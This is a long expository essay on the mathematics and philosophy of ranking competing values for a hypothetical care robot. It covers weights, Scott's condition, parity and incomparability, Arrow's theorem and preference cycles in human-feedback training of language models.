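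These conditions rule out most orderings. If safety ranks above autonomy and autonomy above privacy, eight orderings of the eight sets always treat an extra value as an improvement. Only two of them also ignore values that the compared sets share. One ranks {safety} above {autonomy, privacy} and fits weights of 4, 2 and 1 for safety, autonomy and privacy, while the other ranks {safety} below that pair and fits weights of 4, 3 and 2. *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019) reports that the share of orderings that ignore shared values shrinks towards zero as values are added.

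De Finetti's condition is still not restrictive enough to guarantee weights. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959 that every such ranking has weights if there are up to four values, but that some rankings of sets of five values have none. Number the care robot's values from the lowest to the highest: 1 is tidiness, 2 is truthfulness, 3 is privacy, 4 is autonomy and 5 is safety. The trouble comes from these four verdicts:

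| Lower set | Higher set |
|---|---|
| {4}: autonomy | {1, 3}: tidiness, privacy |
| {2, 3}: truthfulness, privacy | {1, 4}: tidiness, autonomy |
| {1, 5}: tidiness, safety | {3, 4}: privacy, autonomy |
| {1, 3, 4}: tidiness, privacy, autonomy | {2, 5}: truthfulness, safety |

Suppose some weights fit all four. The higher set in each row then has the larger total weight, so the right-hand column must have a larger total than the left-hand column. But each column contains tidiness, privacy and autonomy twice, and truthfulness and safety once. The two totals are therefore equal whatever the weights are, so no weights fit all four.

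These verdicts can belong to a perfect ordering. One such ordering starts by giving values 1 to 5 scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 and ranking all 32 sets by their totals. Among pairs of sets with no member in common, the only ties are the four rows of the table, with totals of 7, 9, 12 and 14. The ordering breaks those ties as the table does. When tied sets share members, it removes the shared members and then applies the table, so {2, 4} ranks below {1, 2, 3}. No three sets have the same total, so breaking the ties can't create a cycle. The result ranks all 32 sets, and the values two sets share don't affect how they compare, but no weights can reproduce the ranking.

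This failure needs a particular combination of verdicts. The four ties can be broken in 16 ways, and small changes to the scores reproduce 14 of them, all except the combination in the table and its exact reverse. But Chevyrev and colleagues note that rankings that no set of weights can reproduce exist for every number of values from five upwards.

It is debatable whether designers should mind. Suppose that on four evenings, one for each row, the robot could satisfy the lower-ranked set, and the designers switch it to the higher-ranked one. By their own ranking, they have improved every evening, yet over the four evenings the robot has satisfied each value exactly as often as before. This is odd, but the robot can still choose, because on any single evening it can look up the highest-ranking set available. In practice, the ranking takes more storage and is harder to explain. Five weights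 would have been enough to compare any two sets, but this robot needs a list of 32 sets, and with ten values it might need a list of 1,024.

### Scott's condition

In 1964, the logician Dana Scott gave a general condition for a ranking of sets to have weights. The condition concerns any finite list of comparisons, with repeats allowed, in which the left set never ranks above the right set. If every value occurs equally often on both sides of the list, then every comparison must be a tie. A complete ranking with the empty set at the bottom has weights exactly when it meets this condition for lists of every length. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) explains the condition in much the same way for probabilities. The table above violates it because each value occurs equally often on both sides, but all four comparisons are strict.

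Scott's condition is closely related to the multiplier test for verdicts on options. Each comparison, written as a row of 1s, 0s and −1s, becomes an inequality on the weights, and its multiplier is the number of times it occurs in the list. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) recounts Scott's proof, which also uses a separating plane.

Designers can't find these violations by checking lists of two or three comparisons, because no list that short can violate the condition if shared values don't affect the ranking. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) points out that violations first become possible with four comparisons, so the list in the five-value example is as short as possible. The sorting procedure for cycles would find nothing wrong with the ranking in that example. Each length has its own requirement, so *Probing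 the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes Scott's condition as an infinite list of axioms. With linear programming, designers don't have to check these axioms one by one.

### Why real verdicts differ from coin tosses

None of these percentages is a forecast for a real robot. If designers apply the same weights to every dilemma without error, their verdicts will always fit those weights, however many dilemmas they judge. Looser patterns can help too. Cover's theorem also applies to the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum, and *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) reports that its capacity is higher when the inputs are correlated. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya say the coin-toss model of pairwise comparisons is often unrealistic because the things compared usually differ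 in quality. Most people would put safety before tidiness, for example, which already rules out many of the possible cycles.

The figures for random verdicts are more useful for judging how impressive a good fit is. One set of weights fit all six of GenEth's driving cases, which involved five duties. Random verdicts on six such dilemmas in general position would fit some set of weights 97% of the time if weights could be positive or negative. If weights had to be positive, and gains and losses were equally likely as before, they would fit about 38% of the time. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the ethicist behind those cases was weighing duties. Twenty more cases that fit the same weights would be much stronger evidence.

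Real verdicts can also be less consistent than random ones. Seven values can form 14 cycles of three, compared with an average of 8.75 for random verdicts. A systematic rule can produce cycles without any mistakes, as the one-point threshold for risk did in the earlier example. Letting each value vote on the options can also produce them.

Designers can correct random mistakes by repeating the questions. If they judge each pair on three separate occasions and keep the majority answer, an independent error rate of 5% falls to about 0.7%, and the chance of getting all 21 verdicts right rises from 34% to 86%. Repetition does not remove the cycle over the heart tablet, because the designers had a reason for each of those verdicts and would probably give the same three answers again.

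## When neither option is better and they are not equal

Repeating a question helps only if there is a stable answer to find. Designers may compare the same two options many times and still think that neither is better. If they record the pair as a tie, they commit themselves to the claim that the options are equally good, which they may not believe.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the woman refuses her heart tablet, and the robot has three options that all leave the decision about the tablet to her:

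| Option | Risk of harm tonight | People told |
|---|---|---|
| Call her daughter now | 1.0% | 1 |
| Call her daughter in an hour | 1.2% | 1 |
| Keep quiet | 2.2% | 0 |

The designers compare calling in an hour with keeping quiet and find neither better. To check whether the two are equally good, they can improve one of them slightly. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument and sets it out in *Hard Choices* (2017). Applied to the robot, it runs as follows:

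1. Calling in an hour is neither better nor worse than keeping quiet.
2. Calling now is better than calling in an hour, because the risk is lower and the same person finds out.
3. Calling now is still not better than keeping quiet.
4. If calling in an hour and keeping quiet were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Calling now would then be better than keeping quiet, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
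5. Calling in an hour is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to keeping quiet.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. A single set of weights can't represent this. To make calling in an hour tie with keeping quiet, the robot has to count telling one person as exactly as bad as one percentage point of risk, and then calling now beats keeping quiet by 0.2 points. Recording both calling now and calling in an hour as tied with keeping quiet doesn't work either. Calling now is strictly better than calling in an hour, so the two ties would complete the kind of cycle that Suzumura's condition forbids.

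### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

The steps follow from one another, so philosophers disagree about whether the premises are true and what the conclusion means.

Some think that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that we just can't tell which. This view suits the robot's case in one respect, because the robot's risk figures are only estimates. Chang replies with an example about choosing a dessert. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither dessert tastier. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, she can add more cream and some cinnamon.

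This is persuasive about desserts, but whether a secret outweighs a risk to someone's heart isn't a matter of taste. Chang argues that in such cases we can still be practically certain that neither option is better, just as we can be certain enough that we turned off the kitchen light that we don't go back to check. Someone who thinks we just don't know how the options compare can reply that the designers are certain only that they haven't found a better option.

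John Broome, who defended the transitivity of "better than", attributes such cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that calling now is better than keeping quiet, in which case the premises are not simply true.

Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. In a series of ever safer calls, the first are clearly worse than keeping quiet and the last are clearly better. If some calls in the middle were incomparable with keeping quiet, the border between them and the better calls would presumably be blurred. For a call on that border, "keeping quiet is better" would be false, and "calling is better" would be neither true nor false. But Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that calling is then better, so the border can't be blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia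 of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this principle controversial and cites counterexamples from several philosophers. Vagueness may explain many cases even if the principle fails.

Joseph Raz accepted the argument. In his example, someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career would not change that. Raz concluded that no relation of value holds between the two careers.

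Chang thinks this goes too far. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so composers and sculptors can be compared. If that sculptor improved little by little, he would eventually be as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that one small improvement can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The objection looks strong, because Chang's argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap.

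Chang calls the relation between Mozart and Michelangelo "parity" and reserves "incomparable" for cases like Raz's. Two options on a par differ in value, unlike two equally good options, but the difference makes neither one better.

The choice of explanation affects what a robot may do. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says that a machine may toss a coin when it faces uncertainty, vagueness or Raz's kind of incomparability, but that parity alone never makes this permissible. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, disagrees. Wang's view seems more plausible, because it is hard to see what a tourist does wrong by tossing a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if Sartre's student should not make his choice that way.

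### Parity in ranking software

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that parity would make ranking software considerably harder to build, because parity is not transitive. Calling now may be on a par with keeping quiet, and keeping quiet on a par with calling in an hour, even though calling now is better than calling in an hour. The robot therefore can't sort its options into groups that are on a par and then rank the groups. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that the training data would have to record how each pair of options compares, which would make the data hugely complex.

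They present this as a problem specific to Chang, because rival theories may be able to keep their relations transitive. But the same three options show that Raz's incomparability isn't transitive either. On Broome's view, "it is indeterminate which is better" isn't transitive either. Any robot that reproduces the designers' judgements about these options therefore has to deal with the problem, whichever explanation is right. "Better than" can remain transitive on all three accounts.

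### Whether a robot can commit itself

On Chang's view, people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to an option. In her example, reported in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Harry may be on a par with Tom and Dick as a partner, but someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend her life with. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't do this because they lack the authority that lets people create new reasons through promises and contracts. When a robot settles on an option, it therefore gives nobody a new reason to favour that option.

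A robot can record a decision and stick to it. But suppose one robot adopts the policy "always call the daughter" after a coin toss, and another adopts it because the woman says, "From now on, tell my daughter." The two robots behave identically, but only the second has the woman's permission, which she needs to give because the secret is hers. In this respect Laitinen and Sahlgren seem right.

Wang reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. An agent that resolves a hard choice, rather than just picking an option, has to deliberate until it prefers one, which means changing its own objectives. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI system do this as people do, because even systems that modify their own rewards work within frameworks that people designed. Wang assumes this without proving it, and new technology could prove it wrong. The argument from authority is stronger,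 because even a more capable robot wouldn't own the woman's secret.

But a robot's choices can sometimes create reasons, because people can delegate authority to it. Software already makes contracts for companies, and if a care company authorises its robot to promise confidentiality, the robot's promise can bind the company.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers or users can make the commitment in advance. If designers program the robot always to keep quiet rather than call, it no longer treats the choice as hard. Slightly improving the option to call can also create a new hard choice. They add that the designers may have no right to decide, which seems correct. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, define a commitment as a pledge by developers to stakeholders about how a system should operate. Such a pledge makes the developers answerable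 for the robot, but doesn't entitle them to decide what happens to a patient's secrets.

The case against letting users settle hard choices for their robots is weaker, because Laitinen and Sahlgren concede that human commitments also lead to new hard choices. If a person's commitment can settle a choice despite this, so can the woman's standing instruction to her robot.

### Choosing with a range of weights

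Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting that a robot might treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and simply pick one. For this it needs a way to tell which options are good enough. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed one, which London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, summarise. Instead of one set of weights, the robot keeps every set that its designers consider admissible. It then works as follows:

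1. For each admissible set of weights, find the option with the highest score.
2. Keep every option that comes first under at least one set, and discard the rest.
3. If several options remain, apply a secondary consideration, such as which option is easiest to undo.
4. If several still remain, pick any of them.

Suppose the designers agree that telling one person is as bad as between 0.5 and 2 percentage points of risk. Calling now is best if the figure is below 1.2 points, and keeping quiet is best if it is above 1.2, so both options are eligible. Calling in an hour is not eligible, because calling now beats it under every set of weights.

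Levi's rule can discard a compromise that no single option beats under all the weights. The earlier options scored (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 2) on autonomy and privacy. If the designers allow any positive weights, the compromise (2, 2) beats the first option when privacy has more than twice the weight of autonomy, and the second when autonomy has more than twice the weight of privacy. But it never has the highest score of the three, so Levi's rule excludes it. Designers who want to keep such compromises can instead discard an option only when one particular alternative beats it under every admissible set of weights.

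Wang suggests a similar design for detecting hard choices. The robot contains several reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the robot prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the robot is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. A single weighted score can't detect hard choices, because it always yields a winner or a tie. A list of undominated options can't detect them either, because an easy choice can also have more than one undominated option. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, since only one includes cake, but the choice isn't hard. The design is a concept that Wang has not tested.

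With a range of weights, parity also requires less training data than Laitinen and Sahlgren feared. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, but if each option is scored on its risk and the number of people told, those 2,000 scores and the two limits of the range determine how every pair compares. This works only if the scores capture what matters, and Laitinen and Sahlgren rightly warn that measured differences often don't match differences in value. For example, a tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first.

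The designers still have to choose the limits. If they lowered the upper limit from 2 points to 1.1, calling now would be better than keeping quiet under every allowed set of weights, and the choice would no longer be hard.

### Two permissible swaps that leave the robot worse off

A robot with a range of weights can make two permissible choices in a row and end up with something worse than it started with. Philosophers usually illustrate this with three options: A+, a slightly worse version called A, and B, which is incomparable with both. A robot that holds A+ may swap it for B and then swap B for A.

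In the heart tablet case, the robot can reach a worse outcome without anyone offering it a trade. At eight o'clock it plans to call the daughter (A+), but keeping quiet (B) is also eligible, so it switches to that. At nine it can no longer make the eight o'clock call, so it can only stay quiet or call now (A). Both are eligible, and it calls. The daughter still learns the secret, but the risk is 1.2% instead of 1.0%. This is worse than calling at eight under every admissible set of weights.

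The money pump for cycles relies on swaps that the robot prefers to make. This robot is only permitted to make the swaps, so it may avoid the loss by luck. If it tosses a fair coin at eight and again at nine, it makes the late call on one evening in four. If it also tosses a coin at ten and at eleven whenever it hasn't yet called, the proportion rises to about 44%.

The usual reply is that the robot should refuse any option that is worse than one it has passed up. A robot that has passed up the eight o'clock call would then refuse the nine o'clock call and keep quiet. This rule prevents the loss without requiring a complete ordering of the robot's options.

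One objection is that the robot's choice now depends on its past. At nine o'clock, a robot that has just been switched on is allowed to call the daughter, but one that passed up a call at eight is not, even though the woman's situation is the same. Designers can again reject the assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments* that only the future matters, but they may struggle to justify the difference to the family. The robot also needs a reliable memory, since a restart at half past eight that erased the earlier choice would make the nine o'clock call permissible again.

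Critics also say that the rule fills in the missing ordering by accident. Once the robot has kept quiet at eight, it acts as if keeping quiet were better than calling at nine. If Monday's refusals still count on Tuesday, the robot's early coin tosses could settle much of its later behaviour. Designers can limit this by clearing the record of refusals every morning, but the robot could then make two swaps over two days that together leave it worse off.

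The rule can also forbid every available option. Suppose that by nine the woman has chest pain, and the risk is 8% if the robot calls and 20% if it keeps quiet. Both options are now worse than the eight o'clock call would have been, so the rule forbids both. It needs an exception that lets the robot ignore the options it has passed up when every remaining option is worse than one of them. With that exception, the robot calls. These objections show that the rule needs careful design, but none seems a good reason to let the robot make the losing swaps.

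### Looking for an option that is better on every value

A robot can sometimes avoid a hard choice by examining its options more closely, which London and Mohseni call value refinement. The robot divides an option into more specific versions and evaluates each. They assume that its current estimate of an option equals the average value it expects to find after the division. If an option worth 10 turns out to have two equally likely versions worth 12 and 8, the robot can choose the one worth 12. The better of two unequal versions is worth more than their average, so the robot can expect to gain if the division uses no resources and might reveal a difference. If dividing does use resources and each further division is expected to add less, the robot should stop once the expected gain is worth less than the resources needed.

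One theorem on dilemmas concerns two options and two values, where each option is better on one value. The robot divides one of the options into two versions. The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs allow for a version that beats everything else on both values. Technically, the support of its probability distribution must contain an open set of such results. The robot then has a probability above zero of finding such a version. If it does, it can choose that version without deciding how to weigh the two values, because the version wins under any weights.

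Suppose the robot has been treating "tell the family" as a single option:

| Option | Risk of harm tonight | People who newly find out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 2.2% | 0 |
| Tell the family | 1.0% | 1 |
| – Tell the daughter, who has just heard about the refusal from her mother | 0.6% | 0 |
| – Tell the son, who will tell his wife | 1.4% | 2 |

The two versions average out to the original estimate. Telling the daughter is safer than keeping quiet, and nobody new finds out, so the robot no longer has to weigh safety against privacy.

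The theorem proves less than this example suggests. It assumes that the robot's beliefs leave room for such a discovery and concludes that the robot gives the discovery some chance, which is nearly the same thing. That chance could be one in a million, and it is based on the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. London and Mohseni call the assumption mild, but it fails when an option already does perfectly on one value. Keeping quiet lets nobody new find out, so telling the daughter can at best match it on privacy. Closer study still helped in the example, but the theorem did not guarantee even a small chance that it would.

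Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that there are no correct weights to discover. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Keeping a list of undominated options only postpones the difficulty, because when the robot acts, it still has to apply weights implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that a robot that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be said to follow human values, and that asking a person every time is impractical.

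This list omits value refinement, which can sometimes resolve the conflict. If closer study reveals an option that is better on every value, the robot can choose it even if no weights are correct. Otherwise, only Spizzirri's three possibilities remain.

An arbitrary choice may do less damage than Spizzirri thinks. Even if no single set of weights is correct, many sets can be wrong, such as one that would have the robot betray a confidence over a missed vitamin pill. A robot that follows Levi's rule chooses arbitrarily only after discarding every option that needs wrong weights to rank first. If the designers would accept any of the remaining options, picking one doesn't go against their values. Spizzirri can reply that the limits of the range of acceptable weights also need a justification, which no common measure can supply. This is a fair objection to precise limits, but designers can often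 be confident that a particular trade-off is unacceptable without knowing exactly where the acceptable ones begin.

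## When each value has a vote

Designers who can't justify any weights may try counting values instead. The robot compares two options on each value and prefers the one that does better on more of them, so nobody has to decide how much risk a secret is worth. Suppose it has these three options on the evening of the heart tablet:

| Option | Risk of harm tonight | Decisions overridden | People told |
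|---|---|---|---|
| X: switch off the television until she takes the tablet, and tell her daughter | 0.6% | 2 | 1 |
| Y: accept the refusal, and tell her daughter and her son | 1.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Z: remind her every ten minutes, and tell nobody | 1.6% | 1 | 0 |

From best to worst, the options rank X, Y, Z on safety; Y, Z, X on autonomy; and Z, X, Y on privacy. X beats Y on safety and privacy, Y beats Z on safety and autonomy, and Z beats X on autonomy and privacy. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle, although each value alone gives a consistent ordering.

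The rule also ignores how much better one option is than another on each value. If reminders alone left the woman with a 20% risk, Z would still beat X by two values to one.

There are six ways to rank three options, so three values give 216 combinations of rankings. Only 12 of these produce a cycle. In all 12, each option comes last on one value, as X does on autonomy, Y on privacy and Z on safety. So if one option is a compromise that never comes last, majority rule gives an ordering.

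### The same cycle in one person's choices

The Marquis de Condorcet described these cycles among voters in 1785. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argued that they also occur in individuals' preferences. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes the experiment behind this claim. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in beauty, and z, x, y in wealth. Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, as majority rule over the three criteria predicts.

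Critics objected that May hadn't let the students say they were indifferent, so some students may have guessed. Guessing would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, or about 15 times among 62 students, so the number of cycles proves little. Their direction is better evidence, because guessing would produce cycles in both directions equally often. The chance that all 17 would go the way majority rule predicts, as they did, would then be about 1 in 131,000. But applying majority rule to every pair would always produce a cycle, so the 45 students who didn't form one can't have done that.

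In a 1957 study, the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the exercise two months later. By Moscati's account, the students produced 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur. Rose attributed the cycles that did not recur to carelessness, and the rest to indifference between crimes that the students had ranked very close together. His explanation is convincing for his own data, but it doesn't explain May's result, because careless students would not all have made the same mistake.

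### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings, and designers might hope that another would avoid cycles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every alternative has some serious drawback. His theorem is about voters, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) summarises it in that form. With values in place of voters, the conditions are:

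1. **Any rankings.** The rule gives a result however each value ranks the options.
2. **Ordering.** The result is always an ordering of the options, possibly with ties.
3. **Unanimity.** If A ranks above B on every value, the robot ranks A above B.
4. **Independence.** How the robot ranks A against B depends only on how each value ranks A against B, and not on any third option.
5. **No dictator.** There is no value whose ranking the robot follows whenever that value ranks one option above another, whatever the other values favour.

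If there are at least three options and a finite number of values, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority rule fails the second condition. A method named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda gives an option one point for each option it beats on each value. It always produces an ordering but fails the fourth condition. Suppose A beats B on safety and autonomy, and B beats A on privacy. With only these two options, A wins by two points to one. If C and D are added, and the order is A, B, C, D on safety and autonomy and B, C, D, A on privacy, then B wins by seven points to six. The robot should never choose C or D, because both are worse than B on every value, yet adding them has changed its choice between A and B.

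The theorem is easy to prove for two values, say safety and privacy, if no two options tie on either value. Suppose A is safer than B, B is better for privacy, and the rule ranks A above B. Now add an option C that is worse than B on both values but better than A for privacy.

1. The rule still ranks A above B, by independence.
2. It ranks B above C, by unanimity.
3. It therefore ranks A above C, although only safety favours A.

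By independence, the rule must now follow safety's ranking of A and C whenever the two values disagree about them. Similar steps extend this to every other pair of options, so safety is a dictator. If the rule had ranked B above A, the same reasoning would have made privacy the dictator. If it had ranked A and B as tied, A would still rank above C, so safety would again decide every pair, including A and B.

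The proof requires a third option, C. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem for more than two options and contrasts it with May's theorem, which supports majority rule when there are only two. Two options can't form a cycle, and independence rules nothing out when there is no third option to ignore.

### How priorities and weights avoid the theorem

A strict priority ordering meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because its top value is a dictator. This may be less serious than a dictator in an election, since always ranking safety first doesn't wrong privacy the way ignoring voters' wishes wrongs them. The better objection is the earlier one, that a robot with strict priorities would override the woman's decisions for a negligible gain in safety.

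Weighting the values avoids the theorem because it uses more information than rankings contain. If one percentage point of risk, one overridden decision and one person told all count equally, Z scores −2.6, Y −3.0 and X −3.6, so the robot chooses Z. If reminders alone left a 5% risk, Z would score −6.0 and come last. Each value ranks the three options the same way in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings would have to make the same choice in both. But to use weights, the designers have to assume that gains on different values are comparable.

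*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that Arrow's theorem depends heavily on the often unstated assumption that only rankings are available. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that the constraints behind the theorem may not apply to AI systems. This suggestion is too optimistic for a robot with several values. Software can store numbers as easily as rankings, but the numbers are useful only if the designers can defend how they weigh a secret against a percentage point of risk. Walasek and Brown (2023) note that if there is no universal scale of value, the theorem severely limits how rational an individual's decisions can be.

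*Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) applies the theorem to words such as "healthy", which depend on several things at once, and discusses ways to avoid its conclusion. One way is to multiply amounts instead of adding them, which is possible if each value has a true zero. Changing the units of one value then multiplies every option's score by the same number and leaves the order unchanged, so the designers don't need an exchange rate between units. But they still have to weight the values, by deciding whether doubling one makes up for halving another.

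Better measurement also has to cover all the values. A robot may have a percentage for risk and a count of people told, but only a rough ranking for autonomy. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, by Hedden and Nebel, discusses such mixtures of scales, drawing on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that seemingly plausible conditions for combining different types of scale contradict one another.

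### Whether values resemble voters

In 2011, the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to choices based on several criteria, such as when scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, simplicity and scope. If each criterion only ranks the theories, no rule for combining the rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions. Okasha also considered avoiding this result by using criteria that measure more than rank order.

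Michael Morreau replied that criteria don't behave like voters. A voter may rank the candidates in any order, but a theory's simplicity is fixed, so a rule for choosing theories doesn't have to handle every conceivable ranking. This weakens the first condition. The reply helps a robot less because, although a 0.6% risk will always be safer than a 1.6% risk, the robot faces new options every evening, and over time those options may produce almost any combination of rankings.

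Conflicting criteria can produce cycles in comparisons of language models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, using three measures at a time as votes on each pair of models. In 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. The search covered 20 sets for each subject, so a typical set may not produce a cycle, and the measures were not moral values.

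Designers must also decide how many values there are before they can count votes. The aged-care research mentioned at the start divides privacy into three parts. If each part gets a vote alongside safety and autonomy, privacy has three of the five votes and can outvote the other two values together. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and that affects overall value. The word "distinct" should prevent this kind of double counting, but they admit that the definition is somewhat fuzzy. Designers could still disagree about whether control over data and respect for a bedroom are distinct.

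Hedden and Muñoz mainly aim to defend Strong Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. This principle is the reason for discarding dominated options. Chang objects that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters in itself, it is another dimension, and the unbalanced life is worse on it. This reply protects the principle but makes it harder to test, because anyone faced with a counterexample can look for a dimension they missed.

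The principle becomes dangerous if designers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". Hedden and Muñoz show this with three people, each of whom could live as a philosophy professor or a journalist. For each of them the two careers are incomparable, even if the professorship is slightly better than an ordinary one:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | journalist | better professorship | professor |
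| Second person | professor | journalist | better professorship |
| Third person | better professorship | professor | journalist |

A is better than B for the third person and not worse for anyone. Likewise, B is better than C for the first person, and C is better than A for the second. A robot that ignored incomparable dimensions would therefore rank the options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Hedden and Muñoz take this as a reason to treat options as incomparable overall when they are incomparable on one dimension.

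### People who rank the values differently

Often the values conflict because different people care about different ones. A majority vote among the woman, her daughter and her doctor can produce the same cycle as a vote among values, even if each person is consistent.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes an adviser that lets stakeholders argue instead of vote. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The parents argue that once they know, the police should not be involved. The manufacturer doesn't want to report its customers unless the law requires it. Under the law, the home should call the police. The teenager objects that smoking for medical reasons would not be illegal.

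The program treats these positions as arguments that can attack one another. An observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the teenager's argument. Two sets of arguments can then defend themselves, one for calling the police and one against. A vote would have gone two to one against calling the police, but Liao and colleagues reject majority polls and use a ranking of the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top. If the program compares the highest value in each set, it calls the police. If it compares the lowest, the sets tie, because both include health, which ranks last.

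The arguments are useful here because they can discard a claim that rests on a false assumption, which a vote can't do. But the ranking of values, not the arguments, settles the conflict between the family and the law. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied this ranking, though the parents and the police would probably supply different ones.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to build the ranking from people's own judgements. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It turned each person's answers into a short description of what they pay attention to in such a choice. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had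 become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. They call the resulting network a moral graph and use PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the values at the top.

The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and one small cycle, whose arrows Klingefjord and colleagues ignored. They say their process "has no answer" to cycles, which they expect when a question is really about who wins and who loses. They suggest separate models for different people, or another method such as voting. Voting is an odd remedy, since majority votes already determined the arrows.

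Finding only one cycle is weak evidence that the values have a consistent ordering, because there was little opportunity for cycles to appear. The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and the 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of them. If the arrows connect all the values, 84 are enough to do so and only the other 16 close a loop. A language model also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could sway participants. 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, but this is better evidence that people accept the result than that it is consistent.

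### Cycles in pooled human feedback

Developers of language models pool judgements on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a single score can't represent a cycle in what most people prefer.

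*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind, and that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The paper assumes at least three annotators, each with a consistent ranking of all the responses. In its model, every response has a fixed popularity, and each annotator's ranking is random but tends to put popular responses first.

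The reason is easiest to see when all the responses are equally popular. With three annotators, any three responses then have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, the same as the 12 in 216 chance for the three values. Three hundred responses contain 100 separate groups of three, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is about 0.3%.

A cycle among mediocre responses would do little harm if one response beat all the others, but Liu and colleagues also prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the chance of a winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses cuts the chance by about half.

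These results apply better to language models, which can answer a question in countless ways, than to robots that choose from a short list of actions. They also describe randomly generated rankings, so they don't show how often real annotators disagree in a way that creates a cycle. If almost everyone agrees on which responses are good, cycles could be rare among the responses that matter.

There is little evidence from actual comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from an existing set of rated responses by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. This shows that cycles can be built from ordinary ratings, but not that annotators produce them. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from preference data improved results on several tasks,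 and concluded that most of the cycles were noise. However, its evaluators were language models, and better benchmark results don't prove that the removed preferences were mistakes. A method that rewards agreement can also misclassify a minority view as noise.

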